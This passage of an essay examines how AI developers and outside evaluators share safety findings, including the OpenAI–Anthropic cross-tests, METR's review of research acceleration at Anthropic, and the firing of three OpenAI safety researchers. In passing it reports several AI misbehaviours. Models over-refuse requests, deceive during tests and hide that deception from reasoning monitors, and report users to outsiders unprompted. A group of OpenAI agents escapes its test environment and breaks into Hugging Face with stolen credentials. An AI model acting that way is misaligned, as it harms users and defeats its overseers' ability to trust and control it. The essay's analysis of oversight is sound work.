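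The grader made such mistakes with every model but more often with Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models. If the companies had exchanged only scores, both might have mistaken that gap for a real difference between the models.

The two companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about which model to prefer, because they may weigh refusals against wrong answers differently. On the factual questions, OpenAI gave the Claude models credit for recognising their own uncertainty but thought that so many refusals made them less useful. It also found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and another answers 90, and each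 gets half of its answers wrong. The first model is better if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, but the second is better if a wrong answer does only half as much harm.

In Anthropic's tests, o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of some extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. So each company found a rival's model overcautious, but on different kinds of question.

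OpenAI mostly tested whether a model obeys the right instructions, resists tricks and gets its facts right, while Anthropic mostly tested what a model does when a user or employer is doing something wrong, including whether it reports crimes to outsiders without being asked. All the models occasionally made such reports, Opus 4 slightly more than the rest. OpenAI described such tests as covering "specialized domains" and welcomed them as a check on situations it did not prioritise itself.

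How a developer judges a model's deception can depend on what it plans to do about it. OpenAI noticed that o3 usually wrote openly in its reasoning that it was going to deceive someone, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid such words while deceiving in much the same way. OpenAI counted o3's openness as an advantage because it makes the deception easier to catch, but a company that did not plan to read its models' reasoning would have no reason to see it as one.

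A company's tests show a lot about its mental model of the danger, perhaps more than its published thresholds do. OpenAI and Anthropic each gained some cross-understanding of what the other worries about by running their tests on each other's models and publishing the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably gained more from each other's ideas for tests than from the findings about their models. OpenAI reports that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, and that o3's good results were similar to those in its internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, so some of the findings concerned models it was already replacing. On the value of sharing ideas for tests, VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone".

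Neither company seems to have published a second exchange. Anthropic has since released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models, which lets anyone carry out part of such an exercise. In 2026, Anthropic also ran simulations on models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These simulations covered far more of the industry than the 2025 exercise and didn't require the other developers' agreement. But the other developers didn't relax any safeguards for Anthropic or test its models in return. Like the 2025 exercise, the simulations also covered only models that were already public, while a company in a race most wants to know about its rivals' unreleased models.

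### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Competitors are unlikely to show each other unreleased models, but they may show them to an outside evaluator. METR, a non-profit, tests AI models and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

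According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

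METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

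Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to do well on tests than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. AI's share matters more for safety than the pace alone, because a company that speeds up by hiring will eventually run short of people, whereas AI that helps build better AI might keep the acceleration going.

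### A conclusion without its grounds

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason for withholding evidence. If METR had found out exactly which practices made Anthropic's researchers faster, publishing a full account might have made every rival faster too. But it is also a convenient reason, since a company could use it to withhold nearly anything it wants to keep from its competitors. A reader who hasn't seen the evidence can't tell how much of it was dangerous to publish.

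The missing evidence matters more because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. An independent economist or a sceptical engineer might well have reached a different answer from the same evidence.

To give its readers some protection, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also removed material, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but METR's Lucas Sato explained that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers who know how the removed material affected each report should put more weight on the published GPT-5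 evidence than on what remains of the Anthropic evidence.

Coverage for the general public left out further detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding covered only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure.

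### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR also objected to Anthropic's public statement that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private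 report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public phrase was consistent with its estimate of 1.97. But a reader who saw only that phrase might have guessed 1.5, the middle of the range from one to two. At 1.5, a year brings as much progress as 18 months did at the earlier pace, compared with nearly 24 months at 1.97. The public could learn of the difference only because an evaluator had read both versions.

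METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

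METR's review summarises Anthropic's argument before assessing it. Team researchers would recognise this as a demonstration of cross-understanding, because METR has to state a position it does not share in terms that Anthropic can check. Of all the arrangements between AI organisations, these reviews come closest to the measurement that the team studies left out, in which one party predicts the other's answers. But METR does not compete with Anthropic, and the understanding it gains does not pass to Anthropic's competitors.

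### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an evaluator knows comes from talking to a company's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has made such conversations look riskier. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

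On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. The company gave no further details.

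Korbak was told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also reports the researchers' position that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs.

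Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. A company does need rules about sharing sensitive information. If METR could get whatever it wanted from a friendly employee, redaction agreements would protect little, and developers might stop letting evaluators in. But a company could also use such a rule to punish a researcher who told an evaluator something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from legitimate enforcement.

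The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on which account is true. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that a monitoring tool has stopped catching a certain kind of cheating, and knows someone at Anthropic who works on the same tool. Before October, the engineer might have called that person. Now the engineer knows that three colleagues whose work involved talking to outsiders lost their jobs over how they handled information, but doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, so the safest course is to say nothing. The three researchers similarly feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

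Formal channels, like the exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum, might be less affected because a lawyer has already approved what goes through them. Informal channels are better suited to unexpected findings, and they depend on people being confident about what they may say. American Airlines and Delta once left the pilots' reporting programme over similar fears about punishment. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without reopening the case by publishing the rules for talking to evaluators, with examples of what staff may share without asking.

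### Government testers

Governments can also test a company's models without competing with it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after their release. The institute, part of the American standards agency NIST, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The test of OpenAI's o1 that December shows how such an agreement works. NIST reports that the American institute and its British counterpart had access to the model for a limited period. They ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release. They then published an overview and a more detailed technical report.

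Using two testers helps because one can notice what the other misses. A government tester may also know things that no company does, such as secret information about weapons that makes it easier to recognise a dangerous answer. But some of the test results may then be secret too.

For rivals, it matters who learns the results first. OpenAI received the findings on o1 before release, when it could still act on them, while a competitor with a similar weakness had to wait for the published version. An institute with agreements at several companies could warn them all at once, if the agreements allowed it to share what it learned from one company with the others.

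Governments aren't neutral between countries, either. A Chinese developer has little reason to accept an American institute's statement that an American model is safe, or to let that institute examine the developer's models. The two institutes that tested o1 belong to close allies who already share intelligence.

### Safety research that stays inside

Most researchers never get access like METR's and have to rely on what companies publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, cites several accounts indicating that frontier developers keep at least some of their safety research to themselves. Its author is confident of this but much less sure of the reasons. Harmless reasons may fully explain it, but decision makers may also have incentives to withhold research.

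An organisation may keep a finding to itself because writing a paper takes weeks and its staff have another model to test. A less harmless reason would be that a method for making models reliable helps to sell them.

Critics argue that this leads outsiders to work on the wrong problems. Suppose ten university groups each spend a year studying how to spot deception in a model's written reasoning, while North already knows that its next model will do most of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. The groups' research may be excellent, but North may not be able to use it. They may also test their ideas on older and smaller models than the companies have, and nobody outside can be sure that the results hold for the newest ones.

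Secrecy is also a disadvantage for the companies, because outsiders can't correct errors in work they can't read. METR found faults in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February report, even though competent people at Anthropic had presumably checked the survey and been satisfied.

Companies reply, with some justification, that certain findings are hazardous and others are commercially sensitive. Tests for dangerous abilities can help an attacker. Research on how models work inside can show how to make them more capable, so some outside safety researchers think such findings should stay private. Commercial secrets may be worth protecting because a company that gives away all its findings may soon stop funding the research.

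But these replies are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. North could announce that its next model's reasoning will be unreadable without explaining how it trained the model, and that one sentence would save the ten groups a year. It would also tell competitors where North is heading, which would do North real harm, though less than publishing the method would. Failed safety methods are also good candidates for publication, since describing them often reveals little about how to build a better model.

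Some researchers have suggested a network of people from different organisations who would share sensitive findings and promise not to use them to make models more capable. This network would have the same weakness as the Forum's rule on permitted uses, because people can't unlearn a useful idea.

An evaluator could instead judge whether a company has good reason to withhold a finding. METR has not always done this. Anthropic's February report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. It would help readers if the evaluator said which redactions it thought were necessary for safety, which protected the company's business and which it could see no reason for.

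### When an evaluator's word is enough

Each of these arrangements moves knowledge mainly in one direction, from the developer to the tester.

| Arrangement | What the tester saw | What rivals and the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Both companies' reports |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | The conclusions and less than half of the most informative evidence |
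| US and British institutes, 2024 | OpenAI's o1 before release | An overview and a technical report |

After eleven weeks, METR understood Anthropic's research far better than OpenAI or Google did. These rivals mostly learned from the published version how fast Anthropic was moving. In the simplest models of an AI race, such news can make a close race more dangerous. It might prompt rivals to hurry, and the redactions, though they may have been wise, removed much of the information rivals would need to judge whether they should.

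Rivals don't always need to understand each other if they trust someone who understands them both. Suppose two developers, North and South, agree that neither will run more than a certain number of chips until March. An evaluator who can count the chips needs to report only "yes" or "no" on whether each developer is within the limit. North doesn't have to learn what South thinks about the danger or why it agreed, because both have already decided what they will do after each answer.

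Suppose instead they agree that a company must pause if AI has made its research more than twice as fast. METR's figure for Anthropic's test scores was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and one of Anthropic's own indicators gave 1.97. If South's results were this close to the threshold, North would argue that South had passed it and South would disagree. They could settle this only by examining the evidence together, which would require the shared understanding that the evaluator was supposed to make unnecessary. An evaluator's finding can replace shared understanding when the question is narrow, the answer is clear and the parties have agreed in advance how to respond.

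Rivals also have to believe that the evaluator is independent. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, but it can work inside only the companies that invite it, which might tempt it to soften its criticism. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, and Anthropic still gave it extensive access three months later, which is some evidence against this worry. But this is only one company over one summer, and a company under more financial pressure might behave differently.

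The evaluator also needs to see enough of the industry. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, and it planned to combine its findings about individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry (METR, 2025). This could help explain the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all developers' models. With similar data from the other developers, METR might be able to tell whether Anthropic had really pulled ahead or its earlier scores had been misleading. Assessing several companies together could also reveal less about each, although having so few developers limits anonymity.

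An evaluator is a poorer substitute when rivals have to fix something. If METR found that a common training method had made Anthropic's models deceptive, it could warn OpenAI that a danger exists, but OpenAI's engineers would need the details to fix their own models. If everyone relies on the same evaluator, they also repeat its mistakes. If METR misjudged the pace at Anthropic, regulators and rival companies would misjudge it too, and most of the evidence that could show them the error is in the part that Anthropic removed.
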